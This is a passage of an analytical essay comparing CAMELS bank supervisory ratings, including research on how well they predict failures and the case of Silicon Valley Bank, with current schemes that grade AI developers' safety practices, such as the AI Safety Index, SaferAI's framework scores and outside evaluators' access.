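Judgment can improve on a fixed formula when risks interact. Under the FDIC's weights, a liquidity downgrade from 2 to 3 adds 0.10 to a bank's average whatever its other grades are. Suppose Alder Creek's largest depositors are property developers who also took out most of its loans. In a property slump, they would withdraw their deposits and stop repaying their loans in the same month. A 2 for liquidity and a 2 for asset quality might each be reasonable alone, but together they understate how fragile the bank is.

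A formula can include interactions that its designers know about, such as a penalty for banks that are weak in both liquidity and asset quality. But six components make 15 pairs, and there may be too few failures to estimate a penalty for each. Such a penalty also wouldn't apply to Alder Creek, because neither grade is weak. Another bank could have the same grades but unrelated depositors and borrowers, and only someone who had examined the information behind the grades could tell the two banks apart.

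An examiner can also use facts that nobody thought to list. Suppose the company that processes all of Alder Creek's payments announces that it will close in three months. Examiners should not have to wait for someone to revise a formula before they respond to a broken-leg case like this. They could often respond by lowering the grade for management or liquidity, which would be better than lowering only the composite because any formula that used the grades would then account for the closure.

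The FFIEC's May 2026 proposal on CAMELS would have narrowed this freedom. Examiners grading a component could consider an unlisted factor only if it was critical to assessing the bank, and only in exceptional circumstances or because business practices had changed. The exception for changing practices matters because a list written in 2026 will not cover a business that banks enter in 2030.

Examples like these show that judgment can help, but not that it usually does. The ECB could find out by comparing the automatic and final scores with what later happened to each bank. It already checks its indicators and the rules for combining them against later results. Bobeică and Oprică measured how far supervisors departed from the automatic score, but did not test whether those departures made the score better at predicting trouble. If the departures did not improve it, the ECB would have reason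 to narrow the range within which supervisors can adjust the score, perhaps with an exception for newly discovered facts.

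## What composite and component ratings have shown about bank failures

Enough US banks have failed for researchers to compare CAMELS composite ratings with banks' later outcomes. In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) used confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations of around 10,000 commercial banks between 2000 and 2023. About 550 of those banks failed. The FFIEC cited the study in its May 2026 proposal as evidence that ratings have predicted failure better than balance sheet figures alone.

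### How early the composite gives a warning

The table shows what share of banks had each composite, counting every bank once a quarter.

| Composite | All banks | Banks within five years of failure | Banks within one year of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 6% | 1% |
| 2 | 57% | 46% | 6% |
| 3 | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| 4 | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| 5 | 1% | 24% | 70% |

Most failing banks eventually received a poor composite rating, but often late. In the last year before failure, 87% of their composites were a 4 or 5, but over the last five years before failure, about half were a 1 or 2.

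The risk of failure also rises unevenly along the scale. Banks rated 1 or 2 almost never failed within three years, while about 6% of those rated 4 did, and 30% of those rated 5. A formula that treated every step between grades as equal would badly understate the increase in risk from 4 to 5.

Correia and colleagues compared ratings with accounts by building models that estimated each bank's risk of failure. They scored each model on how often it gave a higher risk to a bank that later failed than to one that didn't. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The accounting model used profits, reliance on time deposits and recent loan growth. In the tests reported below, the models could use only information available at the time.

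| Failure occurs | Composite only | Accounts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 0.960 | 0.936 | 0.957 |
| In 2 to 3 years | 0.762 | 0.832 | 0.858 |
| In 4 to 5 years | 0.656 | 0.778 | 0.790 |

The FFIEC's statement is therefore right about the coming year, but accounts predict failure better after that. Even within a year, the composite is only slightly better than the accounts. On another measure, which suits rare events better because it penalizes false alarms more heavily, the composite scored 0.19, the accounts 0.18 and the two together 0.32. The composite and the accounts evidently each contain information that the other lacks.

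False alarms matter because so few banks fail. A model based on composites can catch close to 90% of failures a year ahead while wrongly flagging about 5% of the other banks. Only about 0.3% of banks fail in a year, so roughly one in twenty flagged banks would fail. That accuracy is good enough for deciding where to send examiners but a poor basis for closing a bank.

The composite predicts failure less well over longer periods partly because it hardly reflects fast growth. The banks whose lending had grown fastest were the most likely to fail within five years, but their composites were only slightly worse than those of other banks. During the lending boom of 2000 to 2007, few banks had a composite of 3 or worse.

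Ratings also become less reliable between examinations. In *A CAMEL rating's shelf life*, Cole and Gunther compared ratings from the older five-component system with a model based on public accounts. Once a rating was more than two quarters old, the model usually predicted a bank's survival better. Age probably explains only part of this, because Correia and colleagues got similar results when they used only the dates of examinations.

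The FFIEC also argued that ratings have distinct value by citing Allen Berger, Sally Davies and Mark Flannery's work comparing supervisors with financial markets, though the findings were more mixed than that. Supervisors learned about problems at bank holding companies sooner than shareholders and bond rating agencies did, but stock and bond market indicators generally predicted the companies' later performance more accurately. This may be because share prices reflect expected future profits, while ratings mostly describe a bank's present condition. In a related study, Berger and Davies found that share prices moved before upgrades but after downgrades, which suggests that examiners were often the first to find bad news.

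Research generally finds that examiners add to what public information shows about a bank. The San Francisco Fed's *Using CAMELS Ratings to Monitor Bank Conditions*, a survey of earlier studies, reported a consensus that the private information in ratings is useful for monitoring banks. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides, drew a similar conclusion from newer work, that ratings reflect public data but examiners add to it, especially by visiting the bank.

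### Whether the composite adds to the components

None of these studies shows whether the composite improves on the six component grades for a supervisor who already has them. In a 2021 working paper for the OCC, Lewis Gaul and Jonathan Jones examined ratings from 1984 to 2020 and found that the composite and the management grade were each significant predictors of a bank's later performance and risk. But examiners use the management grade to set the composite, so both could reflect the same information.

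In *The Contribution of On‐Site Examination Ratings to an Empirical Model of Bank Failures*, David Wheelock and Paul Wilson modelled how long banks survived and found that the composite and certain component grades both helped to explain the risk of failure. They also found that a downgrade raised the risk more when the bank was already weak, which fits the uneven steps in the newer data. Both kinds of grade therefore contain information, but the composite could still add nothing to a full set of components.

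Adding the composite to a model that predicts failures from the six components could improve the predictions even if the composite contains no new information. This could happen if the model only adds up the components. Suppose weak liquidity and weak asset quality are much more dangerous together than apart. A sum would miss this, but an examiner's composite might reflect it, even though anyone could have seen the danger by looking at the two grades together.

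A cleaner test would compare banks with identical component grades. Some banks with Alder Creek's profile of 2-2-3-2-2-2 get a composite of 2 and others get a 3. If those with a 3 later got into trouble more often, the examiners' choice of composite would add information to the six grades. The agencies have the data for this test, but few such banks may have failed, in which case the agencies would have to use milder outcomes, such as loan losses.

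There is better evidence that the management grade adds information to the other five. *Subjective Assessment of Managerial Performance and Decisionmaking in Banking* (2022) isolates the part of the management grade that is statistically independent of more quantitative information. Between 2011 and 2017, the component grades of banks that scored better on this measure were more likely to improve later and less likely to worsen. The sample of 27,484 banks must count the same banks repeatedly, since the country had far fewer.

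This finding gives only partial support to the critics who see management as an early sign of trouble, because the later grades also came from examiners, who may go on being generous to managers they already think well of. Losses or failures would be a more independent test. The finding also supports grading management separately, whether or not examiners give management extra weight in a composite.

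### Ratings that change what they predict

All these studies face a selection problem, because supervisors act on the ratings. Suppose 20 of 100 banks rated 4 would fail if left alone, and supervisors save 14 by making them raise capital. Researchers would see six failures and 94 apparent false alarms, although 14 of those alarms were correct and useful.

Supervisors can also make a rating look more predictive than it was, because in the United States they usually decide when a failing bank closes. If a bank gets a 5 and closes a month later, the rating counts as a successful prediction, even though the same agencies may have been responsible for both the rating and the closure.

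Correia and colleagues used a natural experiment to measure how much supervisors affect whether a bank fails. Some smaller state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners, so it was largely chance which of them led an examination early in the 2008 financial crisis. Federal examiners tend to grade more harshly. Stricter supervision led to more downgrades and raised a bank's chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, a large effect when only 3.4% of the banks in the sample failed. The experiment can't separate the effect of the rating from that of everything else a strict examiner does, such as making a bank admit its losses.

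More failures did not necessarily mean worse supervision. Strictly supervised banks that failed closed about a year sooner and cost the deposit insurance fund less. The saving was about 9% of a bank's assets, compared with an average cost of 23%. These banks had probably already been insolvent or close to it. But strict supervision also reduced lending during the crisis.

Supervisors also help shape banks' accounts. After an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30% chance of revising its reported equity downwards and a 2% chance of revising it upwards. In a revised version of the paper, Correia and colleagues conclude that supervisors typically close banks on the basis of book equity, a figure that supervision helps to produce. Comparing ratings with balance sheets therefore partly means comparing two products of the same examination. If supervisors stopped checking the accounts,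 the accounting model might do much worse.

The selection problem makes it especially hard to compare a composite with its components, because they trigger different actions. Suppose two banks have the same component ratings, but one has a composite of 3 and gets an enforcement action, while the other has a 2 and does not. If both survive, the composite may have added no information, or the first bank may have been weaker and been saved by the enforcement action.

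There is even less evidence about the LFI system, because it is newer and covers so few companies that there have not been enough failures for a statistical study. Most of the evidence comes from a single case.

### Silicon Valley Bank's grades

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited money, mostly in accounts too large for deposit insurance to cover in full. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

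Silicon Valley Bank had CAMELS ratings, and its holding company had RFI ratings until it grew large enough to move to the LFI system. The Federal Reserve published all of these normally confidential ratings in its April 2023 review of the bank's failure. The bank's component ratings are listed in CAMELS order.

| Year | Bank | Holding company |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7 March: 2-2-2-2-1-2, composite 2 | 14 June: RFI composite 2, and 2 for every component |
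| 2018 | 14 February: unchanged | 13 June: unchanged |
| 2019 | 6 March: unchanged | 11 April: unchanged |
| 2020 | 13 April: unchanged | 8 May: unchanged |
| 2021 | 3 May: unchanged | 9 July: unchanged |
| 2022 | 17 August: 2-2-3-2-2-2, composite 3 | 17 August: Broadly Meets for capital, Conditionally Meets for liquidity, Deficient-1 for governance |

On 11 October 2022 supervisors confirmed the holding company's top grade for capital, and no other grade changed before the failure. Correia and colleagues describe the bank as having a composite of 2, but that was true only until August 2022.

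The bank's directors learned from the composite of 3 that supervisors had some concern but thought failure unlikely, and from the management grade where the concern lay. The holding company's Deficient-1 for governance indicated much the same.

The two systems differed more on liquidity. Examiners gave the bank a 2, while the holding company's grade, "Conditionally Meets Expectations," meant that it had weaknesses to fix. The LFI grade was the better warning because the scale included a conditional grade, not because the system lacked a composite.

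Neither system treated liquidity or interest rate risk as unsatisfactory. These were the weaknesses that, together with poor management, brought the bank down.

### Slow grading

Examiners had found most of the problems well before the grades changed. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, another chapter of the review, traces the concerns about risk management to 2018. In the ratings letter of March 2019, examiners also mentioned weaknesses in liquidity and interest rate risk, but the bank kept its 1 for liquidity and its 2 for sensitivity to market risk.

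| Grade | Supervisors had raised concerns by | Grade changed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank: management | 2018 | August 2022, from 2 to 3 | About four years |
| Bank: composite | 2018, through concerns about management | August 2022, from 2 to 3 | About four years |
| Bank: liquidity | March 2019 | August 2022, from 1 to 2 | Over three years |
| Bank: sensitivity to market risk | March 2019 | Never; a downgrade from 2 to 3 was planned | Four years until the failure |
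| Holding company: governance | 2018, when it still had RFI ratings | August 2022, from satisfactory to Deficient-1 | About four years |
| Holding company: liquidity | November 2021, in six formal findings | August 2022, to Conditionally Meets in its first LFI rating | Nine months |

A concern does not always justify a downgrade, so some of the delay may have been reasonable at first. It is harder to defend from November 2021, when supervisors issued six findings on liquidity and told the company its practices fell below their expectations. From July 2022 the company repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, supervisors accepted the description of this shortfall as "operational", although it broke a liquidity regulation and should have led to a demand for immediate action.

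In both systems, the composite and the components changed on the same day. If the composite had hidden a problem that separate grades revealed, some component would have worsened first. For example, the bank's management grade would have fallen to 3 while its composite stayed at 2. The same supervisors set the grades in both systems on largely the same evidence, so the case is not a fair comparison of the two.

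The review gives several reasons for the delay. Staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticizing them. Supervisors preferred to reach a consensus between the San Francisco office and headquarters. The holding company crossed the $100 billion threshold in February 2021 and passed to a new team, which issued its first ratings six months late. As a result, the bank's May 2021 grades stood for more than 15 months. Cole and Gunther found that a bank's accounts were usually more reliable than its grades after two quarters.

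Earlier grades also made lower ones harder to justify. In October and November 2021, the new team considered giving the holding company a Deficient-1 for governance. Staff decided they lacked support for it, partly because the previous team had given the company a composite of 2 only a few months earlier. This is the closest the case comes to showing that a composite did harm. But staff hesitated to downgrade liquidity for the same reason, so a satisfactory component grade could also discourage a downgrade.

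In a separate investigation, the Federal Reserve's inspector general also mainly faulted the supervisors' work. The inspector general concluded that they had failed to adjust their approach as the bank grew, ABA Banking Journal reported. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance telling examiners to assess both future risks and current financial indicators. Such guidance could improve both composite scores and component grades.

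### What a different structure could have changed

During the bank's fastest growth, no way of combining its component grades would have raised an alarm. In May 2021 the grades averaged 1.83 and the worst was a 2. The bank passed with a composite set by judgment, and it would also have passed under an average, a worst-component rule or a counting rule. By August 2022, when the method of combining grades could have made a difference, the bank had already taken the deposits and bought the bonds.

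The bank's profile that August was the same as Alder Creek's, so a rounded average would have given it a composite of 2. Examiners chose a 3, and the bank's failure seven months later suggests they were right. In this case, their judgment gave a better warning than averaging would have, though a composite equal to the worst component would also have been a 3.

In May 2026, the FFIEC asked about requiring extra justification for a lone low management grade or for a composite driven by one component. Silicon Valley Bank had both. Its examiners had enough evidence by August 2022 to write such a justification, but they had already waited a long time to collect support for a downgrade. Another requirement might have made them wait longer.

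The choice of components may have mattered more than the composite. CAMELS grades sensitivity to market risk separately, and supervisors planned to lower that grade after finding in November 2022 that the bank's models of interest rate risk were unreliable. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, they discussed this downgrade in January 2023 and expected to leave the holding company's governance grade at Deficient-1. The bank's component grades would have become 2-2-3-2-2-3, showing its directors a second problem. The LFI system has no grade for interest rate risk, and the holding company's three grades could have stayed the same.

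The holding company's last grades included only one Deficient-1. That was enough to fail the test that applied in 2022, but the company would pass the one in force since January 2026, as some commenters on the change pointed out. The banking group would still fail today because the bank's management and composite ratings were both 3.

The holding company would pass the new test only because supervisors graded its liquidity leniently. The review concluded that its liquidity problems probably warranted a stronger message in 2022. A second Deficient-1, for liquidity, would have made the company fail under either rule. The interest rate finding could also have changed the result, depending on which component supervisors placed it under. The review's list of open findings puts it under governance, where the company already had its one permitted Deficient-1, but the review's summary discusses it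 under capital, where a Deficient-1 would have been the company's second.

A worst-component rule is less sensitive to such choices. Suppose a company has serious weaknesses in two components, and examiners have a 60% chance of giving each one the Deficient-1 it deserves. If the two grades are independent, the worst-component rule, which needs only one Deficient-1, fails the company 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). The counting rule, which needs two, fails it 36% of the time (0.6²).

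At Silicon Valley Bank the grades were not independent, because the same reluctance to downgrade affected both governance and liquidity. If examiners always gave both bad grades or neither, each rule would catch the company 60% of the time. The worst-component rule therefore does better only when examiners get at least one grade right while being too lenient on another, as they did in August 2022. Its drawback is that one unfairly harsh grade is enough to fail a sound company.

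## How AI developers are graded now

Silicon Valley Bank's examiners could see almost everything at the bank but were slow to lower its grade. The outsiders who grade AI developers, mostly from nonprofits and universities, can publish whatever they conclude. But they see little of what happens inside the companies, which can choose whether to answer their questions.

Three schemes grade each company in several areas and also give it one overall result. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practices in general. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, scores the frameworks in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's method and results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues,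 2025), a project based at Stanford University, measures how much companies disclose about their main models.

| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI's ratings | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 6 domains, 37 indicators | 4 dimensions, 65 criteria | 3 areas, 100 indicators |
| Scale | A+ to F, worth 4.3 to 0 points | 0% to 100% | 0 to 100 |
| Weights | Equal for domains; judges weigh the indicators | Equal for dimensions; fixed for criteria | One point per indicator |
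| Judges | Seven outside experts | SaferAI's researchers | University researchers |
| Evidence | Public material and a voluntary survey | Published frameworks only | Public material and companies' reports to the index |
| Companies | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Date | July 2026 | December 2025, before an update in July 2026 | December 2025 |

In all three, people grade the parts by judgment and a formula produces the overall result. That is closer to how the FDIC prices deposit insurance than to a CAMELS composite.

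### A panel's grades for nine companies

For the July 2026 index, the institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from published material and a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies answered. They gave it to seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Each expert graded only the domains within their expertise, against fixed standards. A company's domain score is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

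"Current harms" covers safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use. "Existential safety" covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
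| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

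The domains count equally toward the overall score, but the indicators do not, because one domain has ten of them and three domains have only four. If an expert gave every indicator in a domain the same weight, the three whistleblowing indicators, out of four in governance, would make up 12.5% of the overall score. Whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, one of six risk assessment indicators, would make up 2.8%. Experts may choose other weights, and readers cannot work out which ones because the experts' individual grades are confidential.

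Two of the indicators for information sharing are whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be made safe. A company could therefore raise its score slightly by cooperating with the institute or agreeing with it.

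The letters also depend on how the institute rounds. Anthropic's 2.66 gets a C+ (2.3) even though it is much closer to a B- (2.7), because the institute treats each value as the minimum for its letter. Rounding to the nearest letter would raise six of the nine overall grades, and xAI and DeepSeek would no longer fail. OpenAI's 2.28 is so close to the minimum for a C+ that one sentence in the index gives it that grade, while the results table and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) give it a C.

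xAI and DeepSeek both fell from D in the winter 2025 edition to F, while Meta rose from D to D+. Some of this movement may come from changes to the index, which added a panel member and two indicators, one for safety incidents and one for military use. The safety incidents indicator probably contributed to xAI's fall, because reviewers criticized the company over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors.

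### What Anthropic's C+ conceals

Anthropic has the best overall grade, a C+, but it got a C+ in only one of the six domains. Its grades range from a B+ for information sharing to a D+ for existential safety, six steps lower. Relying on the overall grade would make a customer too pessimistic about whether Anthropic explains how its models should behave, and would make someone worried about losing control of a future model too optimistic.

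The D+ lowers Anthropic's overall grade by only one step. Without it, the grade would be a B-, because the other five domains average between 2.85 and 2.93, depending on where in the D+ range the sixth score falls. Anthropic could also reach a B- by raising its grade in any one domain by one step, since 0.3 points there would add 0.05 to the overall score. If it did so by publishing more, its overall grade would rise without any change to its plans for controlling advanced AI.

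The domain grades hide differences too. Anthropic received a C+ in risk assessment. One reviewer praised its tests of whether its models can do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers. But reviewers also noted "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", and no company had tested the models the index covered in human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people do harm.

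Anthropic got a B- for its safety framework, which is the most detailed of the nine but was recently weakened. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models, but in February 2026 it made that promise depend partly on what its competitors do. One reviewer thought this change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A reader can't tell from the B- that the company is strong but getting worse, which a bank supervisor would want to know.

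Averaging the experts' grades hides their disagreements. A B and a D average to the same score as two Cs. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers disagreed about companies with no whistleblowing policy and no reported retaliation. Some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of incidents.

Further down the table, the overall grades can put companies in the wrong order for a particular purpose, such as a government's choice of whose tests for dangerous capabilities to trust. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gets a D- and xAI an F, but xAI has the better grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks. It ranks lower mainly because of its F for current harms.

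Grades also go out of date. The institute found in July that Z.ai had published no safety framework. In November, three Z.ai employees contributed to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which covers models whose weights anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote it with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Whether it should raise Z.ai's grade depends on whether the company has committed to following it.

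### Scores for what companies promise

SaferAI grades only the companies' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Two researchers divided up the first round of scoring, and two more reviewed every score. For each of the 780 scores, the team published the passages it relied on, its reasoning and suggestions for improvement. A company can therefore dispute a score point by point in public, unlike a bank, whose rating is confidential, or a company graded by the institute's panel.

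| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
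| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

Anthropic and OpenAI have almost the same overall score, but the overall scores do not show where each company is weaker. OpenAI is 6 points ahead in identifying risks and 7 points ahead in analysing them, while Anthropic is 3 points ahead in treating them and 14 points ahead in governance, which includes deciding who must act on a risk.

The percentages are low partly because the standard is deliberately high. A company that copied the best competitor's practice on every criterion would still score only 51%. SaferAI's first ratings used a five-point scale and required a score above 4 for strong risk management, and every company fell far short. The scores in both versions don't measure how likely a disaster is, so a company that doubles its percentage has not necessarily halved its risk.

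Fixed weights can hide an important gap. In the criteria that the Future of Life Institute (2025) reproduced in its July 2025 index, looking for previously unknown risks counted for 20% of one dimension, or 5% of the total. Under those weights, a company could score 95% overall without looking for such risks at all. In the later results, every company scored between 0 and 10% on this item.

A framework also shows only what a company promises to do. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, although xAI had committed in its framework to sharing those results. Their method would still give credit for the commitment. It could also underrate a company that takes precautions without writing them down. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, write the framework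 that came third.

The two schemes sometimes rank companies differently even when they grade the same subject. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes threats in more detail and makes firmer commitments to monitor models after release. The institute's panel, using SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, gave DeepMind a C for its safety framework and Meta a C-. The companies had updated their frameworks between the two assessments, which may explain the difference.

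### Scores for disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies points for disclosing facts about how they built a model, what it can do and how people use it. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, that submitted reports about their own models for the 2025 edition. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, among them Anthropic and xAI.

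Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports an average score of 40 out of 100 and calls it a significant decline from the year before. Some companies' scores did fall, but the researchers had also changed some questions and added companies. Two of the new companies, xAI and Midjourney, each scored only 14, according to Stanford HAI, and pulled the average down.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* ranked IBM first with a score of 95, although IBM's models are not among the most capable. It gave four companies that sell mainly to other businesses about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they built their models. Business customers may be asking for this information, but four companies are too few to show that they are.

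A high score means that outsiders have more information to check, but that information may reveal problems. A company that published full details of a weak safety test would score higher than one that kept a strong test secret. Although this index reports a single score out of 100, it is therefore closer to a component rating for disclosure than to an overall rating of a developer.

### Risk levels for individual models

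Developers also grade their own models, usually by type of danger. In a frontier AI safety policy, a company decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous and which safeguards it will need if a model acquires them. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that have published such policies.

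OpenAI's first policy, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, gave each model a composite rating. The company rated the model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. The overall rating was the highest of the four. OpenAI rated GPT-4o, released in 2024, borderline medium for persuasion and low for everything else, so its overall rating was medium. OpenAI could release a model only if its overall rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower.

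The overall level was set by the worst component, so a medium rating for persuasion gave the same overall level as a medium rating for cybersecurity, although the two risks call for different safeguards.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision dropped the overall level, along with the low and medium grades. It also removed persuasion from the tracked areas, leaving biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards against that danger before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. Good results in one area still cannot offset a bad result in another. Bergin and Stiroh described a similar difference in bank supervision between a restriction that contains a particular problem and a general penalty.

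Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, grades models by colour. Its July 2025 framework, written with Concordia AI, sets a yellow line and a red line in each area of risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and suitable for routine release. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or release. When the laboratory tested models that summer, it found none in a red zone. Most were yellow for persuasion and all were green for cyberattacks, though newer models have long since made the cyberattack result out of date. A single colour for each model would have been yellow for most of them and would have hidden the difference between their persuasion and cyberattack grades.

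GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version of Anthropic's policy, an "AI Safety Level" was the set of protections that a model of a given ability required. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that weakened the promise to pause, covers the levels in an appendix.

These levels cannot be used to compare companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers define their risk tiers and thresholds differently and test their models at different intervals. Each company also applies its own definitions to its own models. According to the Future of Life Institute, few companies state their thresholds in numbers that an outsider could check, and OpenAI's leaders can overrule the internal group that advises on safety.

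### Inside access without grades

The institute acknowledges that it cannot assess some critical practices, such as how much companies spend on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A thief who copied these files could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Companies seldom publish such details, so grades based on public evidence leave them out. Bank examiners, by contrast, can see a bank's loan files.

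Some assessors now get much more access. OpenAI has given outside teams early access to its models since GPT-4, and it describes how these teams used their own methods to test GPT-5 for risks such as deception and cyberattacks. In February and March 2026, METR went beyond testing a model and looked at how four developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, used AI agents inside their own companies. METR reports in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that all four gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

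According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company went further in October and began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove information in a few agreed categories, such as customer data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

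In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. METR's access resembles the examiners' more than its authority does. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and they can order it to fix what they find. Anthropic invited METR, and METR's main power is to publish. Unlike bank ratings, METR's reports are public, apart from the removed material.

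These assessors give reasoned conclusions rather than grades. For example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the danger of a model automating AI research, which was part of the company's February risk report. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. Anthropic would have learned much less about what to change from a grade of B.

Without grades, though, the reports are hard to compare. A customer choosing between two developers would have to read long documents that may cover different risks, in different depth, at different times. A rule also can't be based on the reports until somebody decides which conclusions count as a pass. Bank examiners both inspect a bank and grade it, but the indices grade AI developers without being able to inspect them, and the assessors who can inspect them don't give grades.

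Outside testers can have access without being independent. Anthropic says that its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. The Future of Life Institute found in July that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had paid some of their outside testers, and that other companies disclosed little about how free their testers were to publish. Testers who hope to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism. A public grade would probably add to that pressure, because a company would object more to a D than to a critical paragraph.

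### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but it does not require anyone to grade the developers. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A vague framework is harder to violate, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less. SaferAI gives them a reason to make firmer commitments, because it lowers scores for phrases such as "may consider".

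New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

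The audits could give graders independent evidence of whether a company did what it had promised. Under the other duties, a company writes its own framework and reports its own incidents, so outsiders still rely largely on what it tells them. The Future of Life Institute already gives its panel a summary of the relevant parts of all three laws, but only as background, and each expert decides whether a company that merely obeys them deserves a good grade.

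## Whether the risks of an AI developer can be put into one grade

Anthropic's C+ in the AI Safety Index covers grades from B+ to D+. Averaging may be to blame for that, or it may be that no single grade can describe such a company. The argument that no single grade can do so has four premises:

1. All six CAMELS components bear on one outcome, the bank's failure and the loss to the deposit insurance fund. An AI developer's risks include misuse of its models for weapons or cyberattacks, loss of control of its systems, and theft of its models. These end in different harms to different people.
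2. Strength in one of these areas does not offset weakness in another.
3. There is no record of failures from which to set weights.
4. The risks change faster than an examination cycle.

If all four premises are true, a composite would combine unlike things using arbitrary weights and would soon be out of date. But each premise can be disputed, and they don't all count against the same kinds of composite.

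### Different harms and a common measure

Bank supervisors worry about bad loans, depositor runs and bond losses because each could make a bank fail. The definitions of composite ratings of 4 and 5 refer directly to failure.

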